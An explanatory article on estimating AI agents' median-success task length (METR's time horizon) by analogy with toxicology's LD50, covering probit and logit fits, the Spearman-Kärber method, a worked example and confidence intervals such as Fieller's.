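# Estimating the median-success task length of AI agents with dose-response statistics

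## What a time horizon is and why it is a dose-response problem

The time horizon of an AI agent is the length of task at which the agent succeeds about half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act, for example by running commands and editing files. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The statistics behind the chart are older. Since 1927, toxicologists have estimated the dose of a poison that kills half of the animals receiving it, and that problem has the same mathematical form as estimating a time horizon.

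### From runs to a success curve

A tester gives an agent a collection of tasks and knows how long each one takes a human. In the collection that Kwa and colleagues used, the easiest tasks are questions that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes just under an hour. Making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. Each attempt by the agent at a task is called a run, and it either succeeds or fails. If a task gives a graded score, the tester sets a pass mark based on what human professionals achieve.

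A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean is suitable because people's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted agents' success better than the ordinary average did.

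Agents generally do worse as tasks get longer. The success curve gives the probability that an agent succeeds as a function of task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define the curve's height at length *t* as the average success over repeated runs and over all tasks of that length in a wider population, from which the tester's collection is a sample. They assume that the curve always falls as *t* grows, so it crosses each probability only once. The length at which it crosses a probability *p* is the *p*-horizon. At the 80% horizon, for example, the agent succeeds four times in five. The 50% horizon, or median horizon, is what people usually mean by "time horizon".

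No tester has enough tasks at every length to read the curve straight off the results, so METR fits a line to them. A straight line in plain probability would not do, because sooner or later it would run above 100% or below zero. The usual remedy is to change the scale. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1, 80% gives odds of 4 and 20% gives odds of a quarter. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1.39 for 80%, about −1.39 for 20%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and a straight line can run through them indefinitely. METR's equation amounts to this:

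log-odds of success = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the task length, and the fit supplies *h* and β for each agent. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% horizon. A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, which makes β, the slope, the amount of log-odds that the agent loses every time the task length doubles. Two imaginary agents with the same median horizon of two hours show how much depends on it:

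| Task length | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 8% |

The log-odds of a chosen success probability, divided by the slope, gives the number of doublings between the horizon at that probability and the median. For 80% and a slope of 0.6, the result is 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.3 doublings, so an agent with a two-hour median has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. With a slope of 1.2, its 80% horizon is 54 minutes. Real agents look more like the case with the shallower slope. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

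### The correspondence with a poison test

In a classical poison test, a toxicologist gives different doses to groups of animals and counts the dead. Deaths rise with the dose, and the dose that kills half of the animals is the LD50 (LD for "lethal dose"). If the log-odds of death are linear in the logarithm of the dose, they equal β × (log₂ dose − log₂ LD50). The log-odds of failure are the negative of the log-odds of success, so METR's equation gives them as β × (log₂ *t* − log₂ *h*). This is the same formula, with failure in place of death, task length *t* in place of the dose, and the time horizon *h* in place of the LD50.

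| Poison test | Agent evaluation | Part in the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Task length | The quantity on the horizontal axis |
| Animal | Task | The unit that responds |
| Death | Failure | The outcome that grows more likely |
| LD50 | 50% horizon | The point of even odds |
| Litter | Task family | A group whose members respond alike |

Each agent has its own curve, as each poison does. A more capable agent is like a weaker poison, because the dose (task length) must be higher before the agent fails half of the tasks.

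The last row of the table matters because tasks in the same family, like pups in the same litter, are related. Pups from one litter share parents and a womb and tend to live or die together, so ten pups from one litter provide less information than ten pups from ten litters. Similarly, one of METR's task families consists of building crosswords of various sizes, and an agent that can fill a three-by-three grid has a better than average chance at a five-by-five one. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until the autumn of 2026, but only 79 families. Treating the 228 tasks as independent overstates how precisely we know the horizon.

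### Where the correspondence breaks

An AI agent can attempt the same task repeatedly, so testers can learn whether a 50% success rate means that it had an even chance on each task or that it was certain to succeed on half of them and fail on the rest. A toxicologist cannot make this distinction when half of the animals survive a dose, because the dead ones cannot be tested again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs on every task. It reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

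The difference matters in practice. Suppose a user can recognise a correct solution and lets the agent try each task six times. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would solve 98% of tasks at least once. If a third of the tasks were out of its reach, it would not solve much more than two-thirds of them, however many times it tried. The difference also limits how much repeated runs can improve the estimate. METR's evaluations take about 1,000 runs, but a seventh run on a task the agent has failed six times adds very little information, while a new task would add much more.

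A toxicologist can weigh a dose, but task length, which serves as the dose here, has to be estimated. According to Nguyen and Fithian, typically about four people attempted each task in METR's 228-task suite, and 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so an expert's judgement was used instead. The estimates can err in either direction. METR leaves out failed human attempts, including those of slow workers who give up, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But the people METR times are new to each task, which makes tasks look longer than they would be for someone familiar with the work. On a few real problems from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, so a horizon is closer to the time a capable newcomer would need than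 to the time an insider would.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons. The confidence intervals widened by only 14%, presumably because random errors on individual tasks partly cancel. Systematic errors do not cancel, and one as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is expected, because if every task is really twice as long as its label, all horizons double and the ratios between them stay the same. Comparisons between agents are therefore more reliable than the horizon, in hours, of any one agent.

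Task length is also harder to control than dose. A toxicologist can dilute a solution to any strength and give it to animals of one strain, but researchers can't obtain a three-hour task of standard difficulty on demand. Task lengths come in clumps. METR's first suite had a gap between questions lasting seconds and tasks lasting minutes, and its seven machine-learning research tasks all counted as eight hours. Kwa and colleagues point out that tasks of the same length also vary widely in how hard agents find them. Because every agent faces the same tasks, a chance surplus of easy ones raises all the horizon estimates together.

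A larger dose of poison is itself more lethal, whereas longer tasks are usually, but not always, harder for an agent. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR cites SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should rise with the hours an engineer would need, but it did not correlate with success. If success does not change with length, the slope is zero, the curve never crosses 50%, and there is no horizon to estimate.

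### A horizon is not a working time

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the task takes a human, although the figure is most often misread as how long the agent can work unattended. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. The calculation ignores how long the agent takes and counts only whether it succeeds, so an agent that finishes an eight-hour task in forty minutes is scored as succeeding at an eight-hour task. An agent also cannot lengthen its horizon by working through a long list, because a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

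An agent can still fail many tasks shorter than its horizon, though people also take the horizon for a line below which the agent can be trusted. In the first table, an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 fails more than a third of one-hour tasks. The horizon also holds only for the kind of task in the suite, which has mostly been self-contained software work that a computer can mark. When METR applied the same method to tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, has complained of people "reading too much into the graph", as quoted in the journalist Derek Thompson's account of myths about the chart.

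### Horizons in late 2026, and two questions

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading agents' horizons have reached about a human working week and double roughly every 3.6 months. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which uses a new suite that contains much longer tasks. Most of the human times in that suite are estimates.

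Estimates of the median have plenty of room for improvement. For an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end was eleven times the lower. For its successor, Opus 4.6, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals were wide partly because there were too few long tasks, but the choice of analysis also matters. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single error in the fitting procedure lowered the horizons of recent agents by up to 20%. Toxicologists have spent decades on these problems: which curve to fit, how to build an interval that reflects the real uncertainty, and where to place the next test when each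 one is expensive.

Even a precise estimate of the median is the wrong number for some purposes. As METR's January note observes, some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. For the imaginary agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 98% horizon is about 80 seconds. For someone worried about misuse, one success in a hundred attempts may already be too many, and the same line puts that success rate at a task length of about 400 hours. Both figures depend on the line staying straight far from the task lengths at which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and a good estimate of the median does not guarantee that.

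## 1927 to the 1950s: the median lethal dose and the curves fitted to it

Before 1927, toxicologists usually described a poison by its "minimal lethal dose". The phrase implies that one dose is just large enough to kill every animal of a species and that slightly smaller doses kill none. *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (Trevan, 1927) showed that this was far from true. Trevan worked at the Wellcome laboratories on drugs such as insulin and digitalis, whose strength could be measured only by their effect on animals. When he injected mice with cocaine, 0.3 mg per 20 grams of body weight killed none of 20 mice, 0.6 mg killed 78%, and 0.8 mg killed all 20. One author might use "minimal lethal dose" for the amount that kills an occasional mouse, and another for the amount that kills every mouse. Those two doses differed by a factor of nearly four for cocaine and about twenty for dysentery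 toxin.

Trevan proposed describing a poison by its effect on the average animal, and considered three kinds of average. For cocaine, the mean of the individual lethal doses was 0.515 mg, the median was 0.490 mg, and the mode, or most common value, was 0.439 mg. He thought the mean was best in theory, but calculating it requires the whole curve of deaths against dose. To find the median, a tester only has to try doses until some kill slightly less than half of the animals and others slightly more. Trevan introduced the symbol LD50 for the median lethal dose, and LD25 and LD75 for the doses that kill a quarter and three-quarters of the animals.

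The median is also one of the easiest points on the curve to measure accurately. Suppose 30 mice receive an unknown dose of cocaine and 15 of them die. If the dose is the LD50, the number of deaths varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.74. Trevan treated three standard deviations as practical certainty and calculated that the dose must lie between 0.430 and 0.576 mg, a ratio of 1.34 to 1. If all 30 mice die, the dose could be anything above a certain level. The relative error was smallest at a mortality of about 40% and nearly constant from 20% to 60%, because the curve is steep there and a misjudged percentage causes only a small error in the dose. An AI agent that passes every one-minute task is like a group of mice that all survive, because the result puts a lower limit on the time horizon but no upper limit.

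Trevan also showed that small groups provide little information. If five mice receive the LD25 and five others the LD75, there is an 8% chance that the larger dose will not kill more mice than the smaller one. For an agent whose log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the tasks it fails 75% of the time are about thirteen times as long as those it fails 25% of the time. If the agent attempts five tasks at each length, there is the same 8% chance that it will not fail more of the longer ones.

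From these calculations, Trevan predicted that single estimates would scatter with a standard deviation of 12.45%, and in tests of insulin on about 27,000 mice the average over twelve batches was 12.65%. However, the mice's susceptibility could change from day to day, and once the median dose rose by 54% while the shape of the curve stayed the same. Trevan's remedy was to inject a standard preparation alongside each sample and report the ratio of the two doses, which is more reliable than either dose alone. Ratios between agents' horizons are likewise more reliable than the individual horizons.

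### Tolerances and the probit line

The curve slopes because animals differ in their tolerance, which is the smallest dose that would kill them. A given dose kills every animal whose tolerance is at or below it. Experimenters cannot observe an animal's tolerance directly, only whether it is above or below the dose the animal received.

Chester Bliss, an American entomologist who lost his government job in 1933 and went to London to study statistics with R. A. Fisher, built a complete method on this idea. In 1935 Bliss, in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, assumed that the logarithms of the tolerances follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If *T* is the log tolerance of an animal picked at random and *x* is the log dose, then

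probability of death = P(*T* ≤ *x*) = Φ((*x* − μ) / σ)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. When *x* equals μ, half of the animals die, so μ is the logarithm of the LD50. Undoing Φ on both sides turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(probability of death) = (*x* − μ) / σ

The line's slope is 1/σ, so it is steep when the animals are alike and shallow when they vary. Bliss added 5 to the left-hand side to spare users negative numbers, and named the result a probit, short for "probability unit". If 38 out of 40 beetles die, the proportion is 95%, which corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and a probit of 6.645. If 20 die, the probit is 5. Bliss did not know at first that others had used the idea before him. Finney's *Probit Analysis* (1952) traces it to the German psychophysicist Gustav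 Fechner, who used the same conversion in 1860 to study how well people can tell two weights apart. The pharmacologist John Gaddum had published a version for drug testing in 1933.

Bliss used logarithms because living things tend to vary by proportions rather than by fixed amounts. Probits usually form a curve when plotted against the dose itself, but they formed a straight line against its logarithm in most of the cases he knew. He expected a normal distribution because an animal's tolerance is a kind of average over its many cells, and averages tend to be normal, but this was a weaker argument. In many experiments, more animals died at low doses than the line predicted. Bliss then fitted the line to the higher doses only, remarking that the low ones were usually of little interest. In an agent evaluation, the low doses correspond to short tasks, which matter to anyone who needs an agent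 that almost never fails.

The same idea applies to agents if we imagine that each task has a limit, the greatest length at which the agent could still do work of that sort. The agent succeeds if the task is shorter than its limit. If the logarithms of the limits are normally distributed with mean log *h* and standard deviation σ, the chance of success at length *t* is Φ((log *h* − log *t*) / σ), and *h* is the 50% horizon. This model is only partly right, because a fixed limit would give the same result on every run of a task, and METR's repeated runs sometimes gave mixed results.

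A shallow slope can also arise from mixing unlike groups. Trevan pointed out that if a stock of animals contains two varieties with different median doses, the true curve has a kink in the middle. With few animals at each dose, noise hides the kink, and the results seem to follow one smooth curve with a slope that neither variety has. A task suite that mixes two kinds of task, one much harder for the agent than the other, would produce the same misleading curve.

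### Fitting the line by maximum likelihood

Bliss's procedure began with a line drawn by eye through the plotted probits. But the points are not equally reliable, and a group in which every animal dies has an infinite probit, so it cannot be plotted. Fisher fixed both problems in an appendix to Bliss's paper, using his method of maximum likelihood, which chooses the line that makes the observed results most probable.

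Suppose that *r* of the *n* animals at some dose die, and that a candidate line gives each of them a probability *P* of dying. The chance of exactly that result is the number of ways of choosing *r* animals from *n*, multiplied by *P*^*r* × (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *r*). The likelihood of the line is the product of these chances over all the doses. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

log-likelihood = constant + Σ [*r* log *P* + (*n* − *r*) log(1 − *P*)]

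At the maximum, a small change in the height or slope of the line makes no difference to this sum. That condition gives two equations:

Σ (*r* − *nP*) × *Z* / (*P*(1 − *P*)) = 0

Σ *x* (*r* − *nP*) × *Z* / (*P*(1 − *P*)) = 0

In these equations, *r* − *nP* is the gap between observed and expected deaths, and *Z* is the height of the bell curve at the point where the line puts that dose. No formula solves them directly, so the analyst uses successive approximation. The analyst reads *P* and *Z* off a provisional line and replaces each observed probit with a "working probit", which is the line's own value plus (*r*/*n* − *P*) / *Z*. A weighted straight-line fit to the working probits gives a better line, and the analyst repeats the cycle until the line stops changing.

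The weights are *nZ*² / (*P*(1 − *P*)). Each animal's weight is 0.64 at 50% mortality, 0.22 at 95% and 0.07 at 99%, so an animal at the LD99 counts for about a ninth as much as one at the LD50. Groups with no survivors now have finite working probits, so the fit can include them with their proper weight. Fisher warned that leaving them out would exaggerate the expected number of survivors. Similarly, an evaluator who dropped the task lengths at which an agent failed every task would overstate its success on long tasks.

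### Berkson's case for the logit

Joseph Berkson, a physician and chief statistician at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, replaced the normal curve with the logistic in *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay* (1944). With the logistic curve, the log-odds of death are a straight line in log dose. Berkson named the log-odds the "logit", by analogy with the probit. The transformation that turns such a curve into a straight line is now called a link function, and METR's equation for agent success uses the logit link.

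Berkson favoured the logistic curve partly for convenience, because log-odds need only a logarithm, while a probit needs a table of the normal distribution. To simplify the fitting, he minimised chi-square instead of maximising the likelihood. Chi-square here is the sum of the squared gaps between observed and expected deaths, each divided by its expected variance. With logits, a good approximation to the minimum takes a single weighted fit, because the weights depend only on the observed proportions. Berkson also found that the logistic curve gave somewhat smaller values of chi-square than the normal curve on seven published data sets.

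Berkson's logit met a hostile reception, as Cramer (2003) recounts in *The origins and development of the logit model*. The probit school held that a curve needed a believable distribution of tolerances behind it. In 1957 the statistician John Aitchison and the economist Alan Brown dismissed the logit in one sentence because it lacked such a distribution. Berkson tried to derive the curve from the chemistry of self-accelerating reactions, but that theory describes a process over time rather than differences between animals. Finney, who was milder, saw no reason to think the logistic curve was any closer to the truth than the normal curve. He added that telling them apart would require a very large amount of data and that the choice would often be unimportant in practice.

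In 1950 Armitage and Allen, in *Methods of Estimating the LD50 in Quantal Response Data*, found a flaw in Berkson's empirical argument. He had fitted the logistic curve by minimising chi-square and the normal curve by maximum likelihood, then compared them by chi-square, which favoured the logistic because it had been fitted to minimise that measure. Armitage and Allen fitted both curves by the same methods to twelve data sets, including Berkson's seven. The logistic fitted better in four and the normal curve in eight, but a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time if each curve were equally likely to fit better. Earlier authors had also removed the lowest doses from three of the data sets, where the results did not follow the line, so the comparison was a less severe test of both curves at low doses.

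The two curves are hard to separate because their transformations are nearly proportional over most of the range:

| Probability | Log-odds | Normal deviate, Φ⁻¹ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.253 | 1.60 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 0.524 | 1.62 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 0.842 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 1.282 | 1.71 |
| 95% | 2.944 | 1.645 | 1.79 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 2.326 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.907 | 3.090 | 2.24 |

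Below 50% the numbers are the same but negative. If the ratio were constant, the two models would be identical, because a steeper slope on the logit line would make up for it. Between 10% and 90% the ratio varies by only 7%, from 1.60 to 1.71. A logistic curve with 1.7 times the slope of a probit line stays within one percentage point of the normal curve at every dose. Bliss had already judged that experiments could not distinguish the two between 15% and 85%. In the far tails, a gap of less than one percentage point can still be a large relative difference, since it may be the difference between one failure in a thousand and several.

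Both curves are also symmetrical about the 50% point, so changing the slope of either leaves the median where it is. In the largest of Armitage and Allen's data sets, from 5,495 male flies sprayed with the natural insecticide pyrethrins, the median depended little on the choice of curve. The logistic curve fitted better than the normal curve, with a chi-square of 6.4 against 11.9, but their LD50s were 66.8 and 66.5 mg per 100 cubic centimetres. The 95% interval ran from 64.0 to 69.1. A third curve, based on the sine function, fitted badly enough to be ruled out, with a chi-square of 73.8, but its LD50 was still 65.0.

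Berkson continued to argue for both the logit and his method of fitting it. In *Maximum Likelihood and Minimum X2 Estimates of the Logistic Function*, Berkson (1955) reported from sampling experiments that minimum chi-square estimates varied less than maximum likelihood estimates in small samples but were slightly more biased. His single-pass approximation, however, gives no weight to a dose at which all or none of the animals die, so the user has to make up a substitute value with the help of a preliminary line. In one series with five mice at each of seven doses, the deaths were 0, 0, 2, 1, 5, 5 and 5. The approximation gave an LD50 of 0.63 mg, while full fits of either curve gave between 0.45 and 0.47 mg.

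The logit eventually became more common than the probit, mostly because it was mathematically convenient. Cramer counted 50 articles using the word "probit" in leading statistical journals from 1950 to 1954, and 15 using "logit". From 1990 to 1994 there were 127 and 311. The log-odds are the natural scale for the mathematics of yes-or-no outcomes, which makes the logit easy to extend to many explanatory variables. The logit link also removes the term *Z* / (*P*(1 − *P*)) from the likelihood equations. Statistical Horizons, a firm that teaches statistics, cautions that this convenience does not make the logit a more realistic description of the world. By the third edition of his book, Finney conceded that what matters is how the probability depends on the dose, and that the tolerance distribution is "merely a substructure". A success curve for agents can likewise be useful even if no task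 has a fixed limit.

### An estimate that assumes no curve

Many laboratories wanted simpler arithmetic than either school offered. According to Cramer, the statistician William Cochran remarked in 1954 that next door to the lecture room where someone was teaching probits, one might still find workers computing LD50s by a much cruder method. One of the better simple methods came from the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1908, and G. Kärber proposed it again in 1931. If 20% of the animals die at one dose and 50% at the next, then about 30% have tolerances between the two. The Spearman-Kärber method places that 30% at the midpoint of the two log doses, does the same for every other interval, and takes the average:

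estimated log LD50 = Σ (*p*ᵢ₊₁ − *p*ᵢ) × (*x*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ₊₁) / 2

Here *p*ᵢ is the proportion that dies at log dose *x*ᵢ. The formula doesn't assume a particular curve, but it estimates the mean of the log tolerances, which equals the median only if their distribution is symmetrical. The proportions must also run from 0 to 100%. If they do not, the user adds one more dose at each end and assumes that the lower one would have killed none of the animals and the higher one all of them.

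That assumption can bias the result. When the doses are not centred on the LD50, the estimate moves towards the middle of the range tested. For the male flies, the plain Spearman-Kärber estimate was above 70, outside the 95% interval of the probit fit. Leaving out extreme doses until equal numbers remained on each side of the estimate brought it back inside the interval. With this adjustment, the method agreed well with the fitted curves across the data sets. It also gave 0.47 mg for the series of 35 mice on which Berkson's shortcut had failed. Armitage and Allen recommended simple methods like this when there were fewer than about eight animals per dose, and thought Spearman-Kärber was perhaps the most reliable of them when there were few observations.

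Finney thought less of the Spearman-Kärber method. Gaddum had calculated that, for evenly spaced doses covering the whole range, the probit method reduced the variance of the estimate by only 2%. Finney called this comparison misleading because covering the whole range is wasteful. A tester who already has a rough idea of the LD50 learns more by placing most of the animals near it, and the probit method can use such data, unlike Spearman-Kärber. The objection also applies to AI evaluations, because the longest existing tasks may be much shorter than the length at which a new agent always fails, and the missing end of the curve then has to be assumed.

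### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives an agent 100 unrelated tasks, 20 at each of five lengths, and runs each task once. Each length is four times the one before, so we measure length by *x*, the base-4 logarithm of the length in hours. One hour is *x* = 0, four hours is *x* = 1 and fifteen minutes is *x* = −1. The last two columns show the number of successes expected under the best-fitting logit and probit lines.

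| Task length | *x* | Successes out of 20 | Logit fit | Probit fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | −2 | 19 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| 15 minutes | −1 | 17 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 13 | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| 4 hours | 1 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

For the logit, write the log-odds of success as *a* + *bx*. The likelihood equations now require only that two totals match. The expected number of successes must equal the observed 58, and the expected sum of *x* over the successful tasks must equal the observed sum, which is 19 × (−2) + 17 × (−1) + 13 × 0 + 7 × 1 + 2 × 2 = −44. From a rough first guess of *a* = 0 and *b* = −1, one round of the standard calculation gives 0.469 and −1.174, the next gives 0.545 and −1.258, and the third gives 0.550 and −1.264, after which the values settle. The fitted line is

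log-odds of success = 0.550 − 1.264*x*

Its success probabilities at the five lengths are 0.956, 0.860, 0.634, 0.329 and 0.122, which add up to 2.90, and 20 times that is 58, as required. The log-odds are zero at *x* = 0.550 / 1.264 = 0.435, so the 50% horizon is 4 to the power 0.435, or 1.83 hours (about 1 hour 50 minutes). Each unit of *x* is two doublings of task length, so the slope per doubling is 0.63, within the usual range for real agents.

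The probit fit to the same data is

Φ⁻¹(probability of success) = 0.308 − 0.735*x*

The line crosses zero at *x* = 0.418, which puts the horizon at 1 hour 47 minutes. The logit slope is 1.72 times the probit slope, close to the factor of 1.7 that makes the two curves nearly coincide. The probit slope also shows that the agent's failure rate rises much more gradually with task length than a poison's death rate does with dose. One standard deviation of the agent's limits is 1/0.735 steps of *x*, so task length must increase by a factor of about 6.6 to raise the failure rate from 50% to 84%. In Bliss's main example, flour beetles exposed to carbon disulphide vapour, a 9% increase in concentration raised the death rate by the same amount.

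For Spearman-Kärber, the failure rates are 5%, 15%, 35%, 65% and 90%. The method needs an extra length at each end, with a failure rate of 0% at 56 seconds (*x* = −3) and 100% at 64 hours (*x* = 3). The failure rate then rises by 5, 10, 20, 30, 25 and 10 percentage points between successive lengths, with midpoints at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The average of the midpoints, weighted by these increases, is 0.40, which gives a horizon of 1 hour 44 minutes.

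Choosing the logit over the probit therefore does not improve the estimate of the median. It moves the horizon by about three minutes, while the 95% interval for these data runs from about one hour to more than three hours. The data also do not establish which link is right, since they are only 4% more probable under the best logit line than under the best probit line. If the logit were exactly true, an evaluator would need roughly ten thousand tasks, spread over the same five lengths, for the evidence to favour it by ten to one on average. Either link is adequate for estimating the median when the tasks lie on both sides of it, and an evaluator who wants a better estimate should use more tasks.

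## Confidence intervals for a median dose, from Fieller's theorem onward

In the worked example, the agent's estimated horizon was 1 hour 50 minutes, but another set of 100 tasks would have given a different estimate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method designed to produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of such repetitions. The method's coverage is the share that actually contain it. In small experiments coverage is often below 95%, and statisticians have disagreed since the 1940s about which interval for a median dose to trust.

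The trouble is that the median is a ratio of two estimates. The logit line *a* + *bx* had *a* = 0.550 and *b* = −1.264, so the base-4 logarithm of the horizon in hours was

*m* = −*a* / *b* = 0.550 / 1.264 = 0.435

Both *a* and *b* are estimated with error. The standard error of the slope is 0.24, so any slope from about −0.79 to −1.74 is plausible. With *a* held at 0.550, the shallowest slope would lengthen the horizon by half a doubling, while the steepest would shorten it by only a quarter of one. METR's interval for the agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 also extends further above the estimate than below it, by 2.5 doublings compared with 1.2.

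Worse, as Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*, a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance, because the denominator can fall arbitrarily close to zero and make the ratio enormous. In practice, this matters a great deal when the slope is only two or three standard errors from zero, but little when it is many standard errors away.

### The delta method

The oldest approach treats the errors as small. If *a* and *b* each change slightly, then

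change in *m* ≈ −(change in *a* + *m* × change in *b*) / *b*

This is a weighted sum of two errors, and the variance of a sum is easy to work out. Write *V*ₐ and *V*_b for the variances of *a* and *b*, and *C* for their covariance, which measures how far the two errors move together. All three come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, and in the worked example they are 0.0751, 0.0579 and −0.0184. The formula is then

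variance of *m* ≈ (*V*ₐ + 2*mC* + *m*²*V*_b) / *b*² = 0.0438

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.209. A normally distributed estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth 95% of the time, so the interval for *m* is 0.435 ± 0.410. In hours, it runs from 1.03 to 2.33.

The delta interval is always symmetric around *m*, so it can't reflect the skew in the ratio's sampling distribution. It also always has two finite endpoints, even when the slope is estimated very imprecisely.

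### Fieller's theorem

The British statistician Edgar Fieller found a way to avoid the division. Take any candidate value μ for the log of the horizon. The fitted log-odds at that length are *a* + *b*μ, and if μ is correct, the true log-odds there are zero. Unlike the ratio, *a* + *b*μ is a plain sum of two nearly normal estimates, so it is nearly normal itself, with variance *V*ₐ + 2μ*C* + μ²*V*_b. Fieller's interval keeps every μ for which the fitted log-odds are within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

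(*a* + *b*μ)² ≤ 1.96² × (*V*ₐ + 2μ*C* + μ²*V*_b)

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of μ gives a quadratic inequality:

(*b*² − 1.96²*V*_b)μ² + 2(*ab* − 1.96²*C*)μ + (*a*² − 1.96²*V*ₐ) ≤ 0

For the worked example, the inequality is 1.375μ² − 1.248μ + 0.0137 ≤ 0. The left-hand side is negative between μ = 0.011 and μ = 0.897, so the interval runs from 1.02 to 3.47 hours. The lower end is almost the same as with the delta method, and the upper end is a quarter of an hour higher.

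Finney describes the same limits graphically. A band around the fitted line shows the uncertainty at each dose. The band is narrow in the middle of the data and widens on both sides, because an error in the slope shifts the line more at doses further from the centre. Fieller's limits are the doses at which the two edges of the band cross the 50% level.

Whether the edges cross it at all depends on one number, which Finney writes as *g*:

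*g* = 1.96² × *V*_b / *b*²

The coefficient of μ² in the inequality equals *b*²(1 − *g*). If the slope is *z* standard errors from zero, *g* is (1.96/*z*)². The worked example has *z* = 5.25 and *g* = 0.14. In one of Finney's insecticide tests, *g* was 0.048, and the delta and Fieller limits differed by at most 0.002 on the log scale. As *g* grows, Fieller's interval widens. A suite with a quarter as many tasks and the same fitted line would have *g* = 0.56. The delta interval would run from 35 minutes to 5.7 hours, and Fieller's from 24 minutes to 12.5 hours.

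With about 14 tasks, *g* would reach 1, where the slope is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero and a flat line is borderline compatible with the data. When *g* exceeds 1, the parabola opens downward, and the inequality holds either everywhere outside two points or for every value of μ. The confidence set is then either two separate pieces that extend to infinity in opposite directions or the entire real line.

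A 95% interval can validly contain every possible value, even though such an interval is certain to include the true one, because the 95% describes the method over many experiments, including uninformative ones. A flat line either never crosses 50% or lies at 50% everywhere, so data consistent with a flat line are also consistent with an extremely distant median. Franz cites a 1987 theorem by Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang showing that, for a ratio whose denominator may be close to zero, the coverage of any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far below its target.

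### Likelihood-ratio intervals

Fieller's method still assumes that the errors in *a* and *b* are nearly normal, which is doubtful when there are few animals or tasks. *Interval estimation of the median effective dose for a logistic dose-response curve* (Harris, Hann and colleagues, 1999) describes an alternative that D. A. Williams proposed in 1986. The analyst fixes the median at a candidate value, finds the best-fitting slope for that value, and compares the log-likelihood with that of the unrestricted fit. If the candidate is correct, twice the difference follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, and 95% of that distribution lies below 3.84. The 95% interval therefore contains every candidate that lowers the log-likelihood by less than 1.92.

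The best-fitting line in the worked example has a log-likelihood of −44.92. Fixing the horizon at 3.36 hours and using the best slope for that horizon lowers the log-likelihood to −46.84, so 3.36 hours is the upper limit. The lower limit is 1.03 hours. For 100 tasks with a clear slope, all three methods agree on the lower limit and put the upper limit between 3.2 and 3.5 hours.

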